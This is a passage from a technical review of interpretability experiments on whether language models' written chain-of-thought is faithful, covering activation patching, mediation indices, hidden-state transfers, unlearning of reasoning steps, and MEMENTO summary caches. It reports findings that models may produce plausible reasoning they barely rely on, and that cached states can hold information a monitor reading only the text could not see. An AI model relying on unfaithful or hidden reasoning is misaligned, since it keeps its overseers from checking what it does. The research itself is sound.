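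Now suppose either place is enough to produce "Brin". Copying the Sava states into the Mek run at the step changes the answer, but copying the Mek states into the Sava run doesn't, because the fact in the prompt still supports "Brin".

Heimersheim and Nanda use "clean run" for the run whose behaviour they want to explain. Copying its states into the other run (denoising) tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other run's states into the clean run (noising) tests whether the original states were necessary. Neither result implies the other. Self-repair, in which other components compensate for a lost one, can make a necessary component look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components compensated for about 70% of a lost contribution, though the remaining 30% was still visible.

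A patch can also be sufficient to change the output without showing anything about the reasoning. In the last layers, the state at the final position already contains the answer, so copying it into another run changes the output regardless of how the model reached that answer.

### A text edit as a patch at the input

Patching the starting vectors is equivalent to editing the text if both names have the same number of tokens. After the patch, every layer recomputes its keys and values at the step.

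A patch at a middle layer changes less:

| Keys and values at the step | After a text edit | After a patch on entry to layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 to 8 | Computed from "Sava" | Still those of "Mek" |
| Layers 9 and above | Computed from "Sava", with the original facts in context | Computed from the "Sava" state saved from the variant run |

If later tokens copy the name from the step in layers 1 to 8, a patch applied after those layers leaves them with "Mek". The patch then makes only part of the intended change, and probably a smaller part at higher layers. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiments on Qwen3-4B, patches at the step had no effect by layer 20 of 36. A null result at such a high layer doesn't show that the model ignored the step, because later tokens may already have copied the information from it.

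One remedy is to patch several layers together, which replaces more of the keys and values. But the combined effect can exceed the sum of the layers' separate effects. Zhang and Nanda patched the outputs of neighbouring multilayer perceptrons in GPT-2 XL, in windows of three, five and ten layers. The peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. They advise trying single layers first and attributing the effect of a window to the whole window.

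A change can also fail to reach later positions. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) describes updating one field in a long prompt, such as the status of an order, by refreshing only that field's cached keys and values. The cached entries for later tokens still reflected the old value. The model never reached the new decision without written reasoning, but when it reasoned in writing, it went back to the field and reached the new decision every time. Experimenters should therefore record which positions the model recomputes after a patch.

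For these reasons, it is hard to interpret a narrow patch that fails. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that transferring short spans of the residual stream did not support a simple causal account of how models carry digits in addition. According to the paper, this result doesn't show that the network lacks information about the carry.

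### Controls

In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's study of written lookups, patches at the step produced the predicted answer about three times in four. The study also includes four useful controls. The last column gives the share of control patches that changed the answer to the donor's name, for the unrelated donor, or to the predicted answer, for the other three.

| Control | Procedure | What it rules out | Result for Qwen3-4B |
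|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | Put the saved "Sava" states somewhere other than the step | That these states would change the answer wherever they were | 11.3% |
| Unrelated donor | At the step, insert the states of a name from another problem that doesn't occur in this prompt | That the model simply repeats whatever name the patch contains | 1–15% |
| After the answer | Patch once the model has written its answer | Errors in the code or scoring, since a later state can't affect an earlier token | 0% |
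| Underlying fact | Patch the keeper's name in the prompt and let the model reason afresh | That a low rate at the step is due to a general failure of the patching method | 83% |

The unrelated donor matters because a patch can have a real effect that doesn't depend on the step's content. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) tested this by patching the outputs of selected attention heads on 32 mathematical word problems. Activations from a different problem still brought some improvement, which the paper attributes to reusable patterns that support reasoning in general. A random-position control would not have revealed this, because it still uses the relevant content and changes only where it is inserted.

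None of the four controls separates the effect of the hidden state from the effect of the word. Separating them requires the model to write the same word in both runs.

### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, measured how much the probability of a reference answer falls when they disturb the states at the reasoning tokens. They gave the model one prompt with reasoning material and one without, then copied states from the run without it into the run with it. (*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) patches in the opposite direction, into a run without reasoning.) For each layer, with y as the reference answer, they calculated:

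reasoning drop = max(0, log P(y | no patch) − log P(y | reasoning positions patched))

control drop = max(0, log P(y | no patch) − log P(y | other positions patched))

CMI = max(0, reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop)

The control patches cover the same number of positions, chosen at random outside the reasoning. The control drop is averaged over several draws. CMI is set to zero if the two drops add up to less than 0.0001, and its denominator is always at least 0.001. For example, a reasoning drop of 0.6 and a control drop of 0.2 give a CMI of 0.5. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call 1 − CMI the bypass score.

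They tested 20 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts. These are the results for nine of the models:

| Model | Mean CMI | Average share of layers with a CMI above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 27.03% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 12.66% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 8.21% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.0452 | 5.14% |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.0137 | 1.94% |
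| phi-1_5 | 0.0092 | 1.25% |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0.00% |

The two other models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, have identical entries in every column, which is probably a copying error.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that models often produce plausible reasoning while relying on it very little. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored far higher than phi-4, a model nearly four times its size, and they suggest that training for reasoning explains the difference. They acknowledge that a low score at a late layer may mean only that the model has already moved the information to other positions.

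The prompts are a stronger reason for caution. The model didn't write the "reasoning" for StrategyQA, which consisted of facts, sub-questions and evidence from the dataset, followed by "Let's think step by step". For TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, only that phrase appeared between the question and the answer. The index was close to zero on nearly every TruthfulQA item, but these prompts contained no reasoning for the model to bypass.

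Another problem is that some donor states may contain the answer itself. The experimenters copied these states from the same token positions in the shorter prompt, where the answer line comes straight after the question, at the point where the longer prompt's reasoning begins. Using them could raise the answer's probability instead of lowering it, and the formula counts any rise as zero.

The control is weak for a related reason. Both StrategyQA prompts start with the same question, and later text can't affect earlier states, so the states at the question tokens are identical in the two runs and swapping them changes nothing. If the control drop is zero, the CMI is 1 whenever the reasoning drop is at least 0.001, even though a drop that small may be unimportant. A score of 1 for just one of the 720 combinations of layer and question would produce the mean of 0.0014 for Qwen3-8B.

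The study did use worked solutions for its 20 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, but it tested only DialoGPT-large on them. The CMI ranged from 0 to 0.868 and was zero for five problems. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues report that it tended to be higher on problems that needed more computation. They also suggest that the model relies more on the solution when it assigns the right answer a low probability. However, the problem with the second-lowest probability had a CMI of zero.

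The low scores are poor evidence that these models bypass their reasoning. Qwen3-4B scored zero at every layer here, but Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane usually changed its answer when they patched a step it had written itself.

### Patching the conclusion in distilled R1 models

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) patched states in three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on its outputs. The models had mostly written the patched reasoning themselves. A typical pair of questions was "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. OpenAI's o1 wrote 200 such pairs. The researchers removed pairs with unsuitable answers or overly long responses, which left 59, 67 and 22 pairs for the three models.

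A model's reasoning about a pentagon rarely has the same length as its reasoning about a hexagon, so the token positions don't match. Zhang and colleagues replaced the end of each reasoning passage and each answer with a standard phrase, then added padding tokens to align the two texts. They copied the residual stream from one run to the other, one token and one layer at a time, and measured the effect with the recovered fraction R.

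In the main example, patching the reasoning token that named the answer gave an R of up to about 0.5. This effect faded in later layers, at about the same depth where patching the tokens just before the final answer began to have an effect. This suggests that attention in the middle layers carries the answer from the reasoning to the place where the model writes it. The same shift appeared across the other pairs. It happens at roughly the layers where some attention heads link the answer most strongly to the reasoning, which are layers 8 to 16 in the Llama-based model.

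Zhang and colleagues describe the patch as highly effective in flipping the answer, but an R of 0.5 is borderline. If the model is equally confident in the two unpatched runs, it means the two answers are tied. A patch that erased the "6" without supplying the "5" would give the same result, and the study has no unrelated-donor control to exclude this. A less worrying explanation for the modest R is that the rest of the reasoning still discussed a hexagon, which counteracted the effect of changing a single token.

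The experimenters patched a token in the line that states the conclusion, and they had standardised that line. The results therefore support the claim that the model uses a stated conclusion when it writes its answer, but they don't show whether the preceding steps mattered. The effect was larger when the conclusion used the same "boxed" formatting as the final answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the repeated format may activate induction heads (attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text), in which case the effect would come partly from copying.

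### A grid over multi-step arithmetic

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) tested which steps matter by patching every equation in short arithmetic problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". Three worked examples taught the model to answer in the fixed form "A=1+B, B=2+3, B=5, A=1+B, A=1+5, A=6". The donor problem had the same layout but different numbers. Qwen2.5-7B, the main model, solved every problem of this kind without patches.

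The researchers divided each run into a grid in which each cell covered one equation and four layers. They replaced all the states in a cell at once with states from a donor problem, and counted a success only if the model produced the donor problem's answer rather than just a different answer. Across 2,000 problems, patches to the reasoning strongly affected the final answer, while patches to the question had little effect.

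The influence within the reasoning was also local. A number depended on states in its own equation or in the most recent equation containing the relevant information. For example, when the model was about to write the 5 in "A=1+5", patching the states at "B=5" changed the output, but patching those at the earlier "B=2+3" did not. Kudo and colleagues infer that the model looked up the stored result instead of recalculating it.

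They had also trained probes to read the values of the variables. Before the reasoning started, the best probes identified B in 50.5% of cases and A in 17.9%, compared with 100% for both during the reasoning. Patching the part of the question where B was partly decodable had almost no effect when the model wrote "B=5". So the question contained some information about B that the model hardly used at that point, which the probes alone could not have shown.

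The design limits what the result about local influence can show. Kudo and colleagues kept the written text fixed and let the model generate only the token they were testing. A patch to "B=2+3" might have led the model to write a different value for B, but the text still read "B=5", and the later steps could draw on that. In Pearl's terms, the grid measures direct effects, which do not pass through any change in the later words. It is therefore a good test of whether the question influences the answer without going through the written steps, and Kudo and colleagues found very little such influence in Qwen2.5-7B. But the grid understates the importance of early steps, whose main effect may be on what the model writes next.

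The reasoning also copies each equation from the question, so the model seldom needs to look back at the question itself. Ordinary reasoning is less repetitive, and even in this task the question had a weak effect on the first calculated value in some other model families. The summary of which equations matter uses the best-performing layers for each equation. If these are the lowest layers, the patch does little more than change the digits. The experiment is good evidence that the answer depends on the latest steps, but not that it depends on anything in the hidden states beyond the text of those steps.

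### Patches where the words are the same

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) comes closer to testing for such information. It compares runs with different prompts but the same response text, and patches the states at tokens with almost no meaning of their own: spaces, tabs and line breaks in Gemma-4-E4B-it, and line breaks and punctuation in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A line break is the same token in both runs, so any effect of swapping its states must come from information about the prompt that the token doesn't express.

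The paper measures how far a patch moves the model's distribution over next tokens towards the one in the other run. Patches at these tokens recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the difference between the runs as patches at the same number of random tokens. The comparison somewhat favours these tokens, because the researchers chose them after an earlier analysis ranked them as influential. A shift in the distribution is also weaker evidence than a changed answer. Still, the result is evidence that the question affects the output through the hidden states at the reasoning tokens. Neither the R1 study nor the arithmetic grid could separate this effect from the effect of the words.

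### Removing a step from the weights

Text edits and patches leave the model's weights unchanged, so the model may be able to restore a deleted fact from what it learned in training. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, tried to erase the fact from the weights. They had a model write out its reasoning, then split the text into sentences and trained the model a little more to make one sentence less probable. This training changed only one matrix in each multilayer perceptron and targeted only content words, so that the model would lose the information but could still write out its reasoning. They asked the question again and had the model answer directly. If erasing any one sentence changed the answer, they counted the reasoning as faithful.

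This method needs controls for the same reason patching does. Tutek and colleagues checked that the sentence had become less probable (by 19% to 72% on average, depending on the model and dataset). They also checked that the model gave the same answers to at least 94% of other questions from the dataset, and that its general exam score barely changed.

Across four small models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, erasing a sentence changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, erasing a sentence changed the answer more often than having another model insert a mistake into the text. For Llama-3-8B on school science questions, erasing changed 39.6% of answers and inserted mistakes changed 16.2%. The largest exception was Phi-3 on StrategyQA, where erasing changed 22.2% and inserted mistakes changed 49.7%. The training also reduced the probability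 of the sentences least for this combination. Tutek and colleagues regard their score as a lower bound, since the training may fail to erase the information or the model may have another way to reach the same answer.

However, the model writes no reasoning when it answers the second time. A changed answer therefore suggests that the knowledge in the step supports the direct answer, not that the model uses the written step, or the hidden states at its tokens, when it does reason in writing. As Zaman and Srivastava note, the test applies only if the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, which excludes the problems where written reasoning changes the answer. The test also couldn't be used on the Zorb question, because the facts about Mek and Sava are in the prompt and the weights contain nothing about them to erase.

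## Moving hidden states into a run without reasoning

In most of the patching experiments so far, the patched run already contained written reasoning. Another design is to save hidden states while the model reasons in writing and insert them into a direct-answer run, where the model gets the same question but answers immediately. If the direct answer improves, the saved states may have carried something useful.

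Suppose the model answers the Zorb question directly with "Mek", giving the keeper instead of the keeper's rival. In a second run it writes "The keeper of Zorb is Mek" and then answers "Tolu". The experimenter saves the layer-20 hidden state at the written "Mek" and copies it into layer 20 of the direct-answer run at the last prompt token, where the model generates its first word. The other prompt tokens keep their own states, so the model can still look up the facts. If it now answers "Tolu", the saved state was sufficient to correct the answer.

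As with other patches, a state can be sufficient to produce an answer without being necessary. The model may not have relied on that state for its original answer, because other tokens may have carried the same information.

### One hidden state at a time

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* reports this experiment for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the other, the direct prompt, asked for only the final number. Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without, while Qwen solved 89.2% with reasoning and 19.8% without. The researchers copied the state of one reasoning token at one layer into the last position of the direct prompt, then let the model write up to 400 tokens. They repeated this for every reasoning token at about half the layers.

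At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen, including nearly all the problems on which the written reasoning had failed. Only six of Llama's 211 failed chains had no state that produced the right answer. Successful patches were rarer in these 211 chains, with a median share of 8.1%. The paper concludes that the hidden states can contain enough information to solve a problem even when the written chain ends in a wrong answer.

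One success per problem is a lenient standard. Llama's reasoning averages 172 tokens per problem, according to the follow-up paper, so at 16 layers each problem gets about 2,750 attempts. A model that simply reasoned afresh that many times, with some randomness, would probably also solve most problems at least once. Success rates for particular kinds of patch are more informative:

| Source of the state | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
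|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| First quarter of the reasoning | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning | 22.0% | 23.2% |
| Verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| People and things in the problem | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Results of calculations | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Numbers going into calculations | 13.2% | 11.5% |

The states from early in the reasoning, before the model has calculated much, work best, and the states at calculated numbers are among the worst. This pattern would be odd if the patches worked by supplying partial results.

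After the patch, 62.5% of Llama's answers were right when it wrote out full reasoning, but 10.8% were right when it gave only a short final answer, hardly more than the 8.7% without a patch. This suggests that a single state seldom supplies the answer itself and helps mainly when it gets the model to write out steps, which the direct prompt had told it not to do.

The kind of token affects how likely this is. A patch from the word "splitting" made the model begin "splitting the check means you pay 50% of the bill" and continue reasoning from there. Patches from numbers led to a bare answer in 69% to 81% of cases. This may explain much of the gap between verbs and numbers, but not all of it, because even full reasoning was correct less often when a number had triggered it.

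The researchers also varied how much the model could write. When it could write fewer than 25 tokens, states from the last quarter of the reasoning worked best, but only after a search over at least 50 combinations of position and layer. With a higher limit, a single combination in the first quarter recovered 71% to 80% of the problems. The 80% is close to Llama's 84.6% with ordinary written reasoning, as one would expect if the patch mostly switches the model from answering directly to reasoning.

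Some of the patched run's successes on problems the original chain got wrong also look like second attempts. In a problem about a plane, the original chain correctly calculated that the extra distance takes 5 hours, but then subtracted 3 hours and answered 2. The patched run did the same division and answered 5. In another problem, the original chain mistakenly multiplied by 0.145, while the patched run calculated 45% correctly. Neither case shows that the hidden states held a correct solution while the model was writing a wrong one.

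The researchers ran one control to test whether the effect depended on the content of the states. On 100 problems, they took about 65,000 patches that had worked and replaced each with a random vector of the same length. The random vectors still produced the right answer 20.7% of the time, and the researchers attribute the remaining four fifths of the effect to content.

That comparison favours the real states because the researchers selected only the successful ones, which gave them a success rate of 100%. Over all positions, Llama's real states succeeded 20% to 31% of the time, depending on the layer. The researchers didn't test random vectors over all positions, where they might do much worse than 20.7%, since problems that are easy to recover contribute more of the selected patches. They also didn't try states from reasoning about other problems, which could start the model reasoning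 without containing any of the solution.

### A separate direction for each question

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* extends the experiment to 25 tasks with the same two models, using GSM8K, StrategyQA and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers patched the reasoning states at three late layers into the direct prompt and labelled each state by whether the model then answered correctly. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's led to correct answers. Probes could predict these labels on new questions, with mean AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80.

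The researchers then combined the states from each question's own reasoning:

direction = average of the states that worked − ½ × average of the states that failed

Before the model generated anything, they rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point in this direction, keeping its length the same. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 25 tasks.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
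|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direction for the question | 85% | 86% |
| Average of the question's failed states | 9% | 16% |
| One direction averaged over the task | 46% | 50% |

With the question's own direction, the models wrote an average of 19 tokens, about a tenth as many as when reasoning. The paper concludes that writing out the whole chain isn't the shortest way to reach the answer.

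However, the researchers needed the correct answer to sort the states, so the comparison with written reasoning is uneven. Someone with the answer key could also generate many chains of reasoning and keep one that ended correctly. The method also has a weakness on yes-or-no questions, because if the correct answer is "yes", any state that pushes the model towards "yes" counts as working, even if it has nothing to do with solving the question.

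Qwen's results on a causal judgement task fit this explanation. The probe scored 0.52, about the same as guessing, yet using each question's own direction raised accuracy from 56% to 86%. If each direction simply pushes towards the right option, it pushes towards "yes" on some questions and "no" on others. A probe would then find no common pattern, and averaging the directions would cancel them out. The researchers also trained a model to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt, without the answer key, but the predicted directions did not improve accuracy.

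A simple push towards one option is a less plausible explanation on GSM8K, because the answer can be any number. With the direction, Llama's accuracy rose from 9% to 86%, and it usually wrote out some working. In one problem, Ali has $21 and receives half of $100. Llama answered 121 without the direction; with it, the model added 21 and 50 and answered 71.

Part of this gain doesn't depend on the particular problem. The direction averaged over all of GSM8K can hardly contain the solution to any one problem, but it raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 32% and Qwen's from 20% to 44%. Both models also improved by more than 40 points on multistep arithmetic. A shared tendency to start writing steps would explain these gains. Raising Llama's accuracy further, to 86%, required states selected for each problem.

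### Transferring features and attention heads

A hidden state mixes many kinds of information. To transfer only some of it, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of learned directions called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each one corresponds to a recognisable concept.

*How does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) used this method on GSM8K with two older models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. Its "chain of thought" condition was a prompt with three worked examples before the question. The hidden state came from the last prompt token at layer 2, before the model had written any reasoning. The experiment therefore tests the effect of worked examples and can't show what the states at a model's own reasoning tokens contain.

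In the larger model, moving the 20 features that differed most between the two conditions into the run without examples usually raised the log-probability of the correct answer. In the smaller model, the effects varied widely and were often harmful.

Randomly chosen features often helped the larger model more than the top-ranked ones. In Chen and colleagues' example, the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 1.2 to 4.3. They infer that the useful information is spread over many features. But they trained a separate autoencoder for each condition, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, point out that the features of two autoencoders aren't directly comparable, since the fiftieth feature in one may be unrelated to the fiftieth in the other. So some of the improvement could come from changing the hidden state in ways unrelated to what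 the features represent.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* transfers the outputs of attention heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B, using 32 word problems from the SVAMP dataset. Here the model does write its own reasoning. The researchers copied one head's output at one reasoning token into the direct-answer run, just after the words "The answer is". No single head changed the output meaningfully. The researchers then grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, picked the three most effective heads for each group and patched them all together. This moved the model's predictions much closer to those in the run with reasoning, which suggests that the signal is spread over many heads.

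To test whether the model needs these heads, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero while it reasoned. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 0%, compared with 37.5% when they zeroed randomly chosen heads. But the heads aren't specific to reasoning, since zeroing them also reduced accuracy on bare sums such as 14 + 312 from 34.4% to 9.4%. In a stricter control, the researchers zeroed heads selected by their response to random activations, and accuracy with reasoning fell to 12.5%. On 32 problems, that is only four more right answers than with the heads chosen for their reasoning signal, so some of the chosen heads may be ones the model needs in general.

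### Removing what the two runs share

Chen and colleagues add features to a run without worked examples to see whether they help. Wang and colleagues remove features from the direct-answer run to see whether the answer depends on them. They tested five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets and used one autoencoder for both runs at each layer, so the features are comparable. For each question, they saved the hidden state at the answer position in a direct-answer run and in a run with written reasoning, and found the features active in both. They then subtracted these shared features from the direct run's state:

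Δp = P(direct answer | state intact) − P(direct answer | shared features removed)

Removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability far more than removing the same number of features active in only one run, which had almost no effect. For Qwen3-8B on LogiQA, removing the shared features had 96% of the effect of removing every active feature. A closer match between the two runs' features weakly predicted a larger drop. Questions with an above-median match were only 8% more likely than average to have an above-median drop.

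This is better evidence of reliance than a successful transfer because it tests what the direct answer uses, but it doesn't show that the model relies on its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues took both states just before the model answered, and used only questions it answered the same way with and without reasoning. The shared features could therefore be ones the model needs to produce that answer, however it reached it. They report further checks that these features don't merely represent which answer the model gives and aren't just active everywhere. But removing an equal number of the strongest features in the direct run had only a slightly larger effect, so the shared features may mostly be the strongest ones.

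### When a random vector works as well

Tai (2026), in *Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking*, tested whether the source of a transferred state matters. Tai took GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B normally solved, and misled the models into a wrong answer by adding either a set of worked examples with wrong answers or a distracting puzzle. Tai then replaced the hidden state at one layer, for the first generated token only, with the state from a run on the same problem without the misleading material, a random vector of matching scale, or all zeros. The table shows how often the models returned to the right answer.

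| Model and misleading material | Problems | State from the right run | Random vector | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, wrong examples | 15 | 40% | 53% | 47% |
| Llama, puzzle | 60 | 38% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen, puzzle | 31 | 61% | 39% | 16% |
| Llama, wrong examples | 30 | 63% | 23% | 37% |

In the first two settings, random vectors recovered the answer at least as often as the states from the right run. The samples are small, and for Llama with the puzzle, the 95% interval for the difference includes a five-point advantage for the right states. For Llama with wrong examples, the right states did better than random vectors by 40 points, with an interval from 17 to 60, so their content clearly mattered in that setting.

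Qwen's result on the puzzle is an intermediate case. The right states recovered 61% of the answers, more than random vectors did, but Tai also recovered 55% by using a single state from one unrelated problem for all the others. A realistic hidden state may have been enough, even if it contained nothing about the problem being solved.

Tai's models could already solve these problems, so a patch only had to disrupt the effect of the misleading material. A direct-answer run instead has an instruction not to show any steps. If a patch weakens the effect of that instruction, the model may start reasoning and solve the problem from the prompt. This could be why random vectors worked 20.7% of the time in the GSM8K experiment.

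A successful transfer shows that intervening at that point can improve the answer, but without a control for the source, it doesn't show that the saved state contained the solution. As a control, the GSM8K experiment would need to transfer states from the same kinds of token in reasoning about other problems, and try them at every position, not only where the real state had worked. In the study of attention heads, activations from other problems also helped, so only the extra improvement from the right problem's activations is evidence that they carried information about that problem. As with probes, researchers should also choose the layer and position using problems separate from the ones they test on.

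Because both runs use the same question, a right answer could still come from either the saved state or the model solving the problem again, even with these controls. To distinguish the two with a counterfactual pair, the experimenter could save the state at "Sava" from reasoning about the variant prompt, where Sava is the keeper of Zorb, and insert it into a direct-answer run on the original prompt, where the keeper is Mek. The answer should be "Tolu" if the patch merely starts the model reasoning, and "Brin" if the state carries the keeper's identity into the answer.

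## Removing the text or the stored state, one at a time

Transferring a state into a direct-answer run adds the state without the words that produced it. Experimenters can also remove either the state or the words. One test keeps the words but discards the states computed at them, and another requires a model to retain information it has never written down. Both tests bear on a claim about what carries a computation from one token to the next.

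### Tokens as a whiteboard

Levy and colleagues compare a language model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets to what it was when they came in. In each interval they can read the board and add one word. To make progress, they have to write down intermediate results. An outsider who reads the board sees what the person needed for the next interval, perhaps in private abbreviations, but not the mental arithmetic in between.

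On this view, the common word "scratchpad" is misleading because a person with a scratchpad also has a memory, while a model has only the tokens. Levy and colleagues illustrate the point with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), each of which a program can calculate from all the earlier ones. A program that extends the sequence one term at a time relies on the terms it has written, but those terms don't explain how it got 42. Another program might calculate two terms at a time and write only the second, leaving half of its results unwritten.

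The analogy leaves out that a model rereading the board also recomputes the hidden states at every word. If the state at "Mek" contained "Tolu" the first time, it will contain it every time, as long as the facts about Zorb are still on the board. To test whether the model uses this unexpressed information, an experimenter can keep the step and erase some of the text before it.

### Keeping a summary and recomputing its states

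A method for saving memory makes this possible. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. In the training data, a block averages about 1,150 tokens and a summary about 194. Once the summary is complete, the software deletes the block's keys and values, so later tokens can attend only to the prompt, the summaries and the current block. The summary's keys and values, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block, stay in the cache.

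Suppose a block works out that Mek is the keeper of Zorb and that Mek's rival is Tolu, but the summary records only "keeper: Mek". The states at the summary may still contain "Tolu". To find out whether the model uses such leftovers, Kontonis and colleagues compared two conditions on the same trained version of Qwen3-8B:

- Normal: the block disappears, and the summary keeps its original keys and values.
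- Restart: the model writes the summary in the same way, with the block in view. The software then discards the cache and has the model reread the prompt and the summaries without any blocks.

A restart keeps the summary's words but replaces their states at every layer, so it is a much wider patch than most described so far. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy was 66.1% normally and 50.8% with restarts. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the cached states carry information in addition to what the readable summary contains.

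The text is identical only up to each restart. After the first restart, the model writes its next block from changed states, so that block and its summary may differ from what it would otherwise have written. The 15.3-point drop combines the effects of all the restarts in a solution, including any changes they cause in the later text.

In an ordinary run, where all the text stays visible, recomputing the keys and values would change nothing apart from rounding errors, because the same tokens give the same states. The restart has an effect only because the model rereads the summary with less text visible than when it wrote the summary. Levy and colleagues' argument assumes that the model can reread everything, so *MEMENTO* doesn't refute it, but does show that the assumption matters. Once software deletes text and keeps states that depended on it, the cache holds information that the remaining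 tokens can't restore and that someone monitoring only the summaries couldn't access.

### What the drop could mean

Kontonis and colleagues ran each problem 64 times in the normal condition and 8 times with restarts. This imbalance matters little, because with 240 restart runs the sampling error on these 30 problems is about three points at most, far less than the drop. The small number of problems is a bigger limitation, since the drop could be considerably larger or smaller on another set.

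The main difficulty is that the model had never had to continue from summary states computed without the block during training. It trained first with all the text visible and then with finished blocks hidden, as in the normal condition. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the unfamiliar states and not from the missing information. Training may also have encouraged the model to leave information in the states, since they were always available to later tokens. A model trained with restarts might have learned to write fuller summaries.

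One useful experiment would be to train a second model with restarts throughout and compare it with the first. Another would be an unrelated-donor control, in which the model rereads each summary with a block from a different problem in view. If accuracy fell as far as it did with restarts, the loss of the original block's content would explain the drop. If it fell much further, the wrong block would itself be lowering accuracy, and the control would have to be less disruptive.

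### A passcode in a hidden block

To test what the summary states can contain, Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of real reasoning about AIME 2025 problems. The summaries in these texts were unrelated to the passcode. The researchers ran the model over 15,000 such texts with finished blocks hidden, then trained a probe to read the digits from the keys and values at a summary. No passcode in the test set occurred in the training set, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising whole codes. Random guessing would get each digit right 10% of the time.

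| Summary probed | Access to the passcode | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None, since it comes before the passcode | 10% | 10% |
| Second | Direct, while the model reads the block | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third | Indirect, through the second summary's states | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The first summary is the control, where a score above 10% would have revealed a mistake in the method. The third summary is the most interesting case because the block with the passcode was gone before the model reached it, so the digits could have arrived only through the states at the second summary. But the signal is faint. If errors on different digits are independent, a probe that gets each digit right 26.7% of the time would get the whole passcode right about once in 700 attempts. Nearly all of the signal was in the higher layers. On the third summary in the smaller model, the probe scored 10.8%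 from the fourth layer alone and 26.5% from the last layer.

The probe doesn't show that the model uses the digits, which were useless for the mathematics. Kontonis and colleagues found the same leak in a four-layer model trained on artificial data. The leak stayed constant during training while the model got better at its task. They take this as a sign that the leak comes from the architecture. It also suggests that the leak contributed little to the improvement. The restart experiment shows that the summary states matter for accuracy, and the probe shows that they can hold details missing from the words, but neither identifies the details that the model needed for the AIME problems.

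### A secret with nowhere to go

A chat model that hosts a game of Hangman has to remember a word without writing it down. In many chat systems, the model can choose a word in its private reasoning, but the software deletes that reasoning before the next turn. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a resulting failure in a November 2025 conversation with Gemini 3. According to its reasoning summary, the model chose "GALAXY" in the first turn. When the user later asked whether the word contained an A, the reasoning gave the word as "JUNGLE", and the model answered no.

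Comparing summaries of private reasoning is not a general test, so Baldelli and colleagues compare what the model does in copies of the same conversation:

1. A scripted player opens the game and asks the model to choose a word privately.
2. The player guesses letters for four turns.
3. The experimenters copy the conversation into several branches.
4. In one branch, the player asks the model to reveal the word.
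5. In each of the others, the player asks whether the secret is a particular word. There are five candidates, including the revealed word, and all of them should fit the letters on the board.

The model passes if it confirms the revealed word and denies the other four. It fails if it gave the word away before the branches split. In a second task, the model plays a patient with a secret illness and answers questions about symptoms. The table shows the percentage of 50 games the model passed. "Private notes" are a short memory that the player never sees and that a separate step rewrites after every turn.

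| Task and model | Conversation only | Past reasoning kept | Private notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
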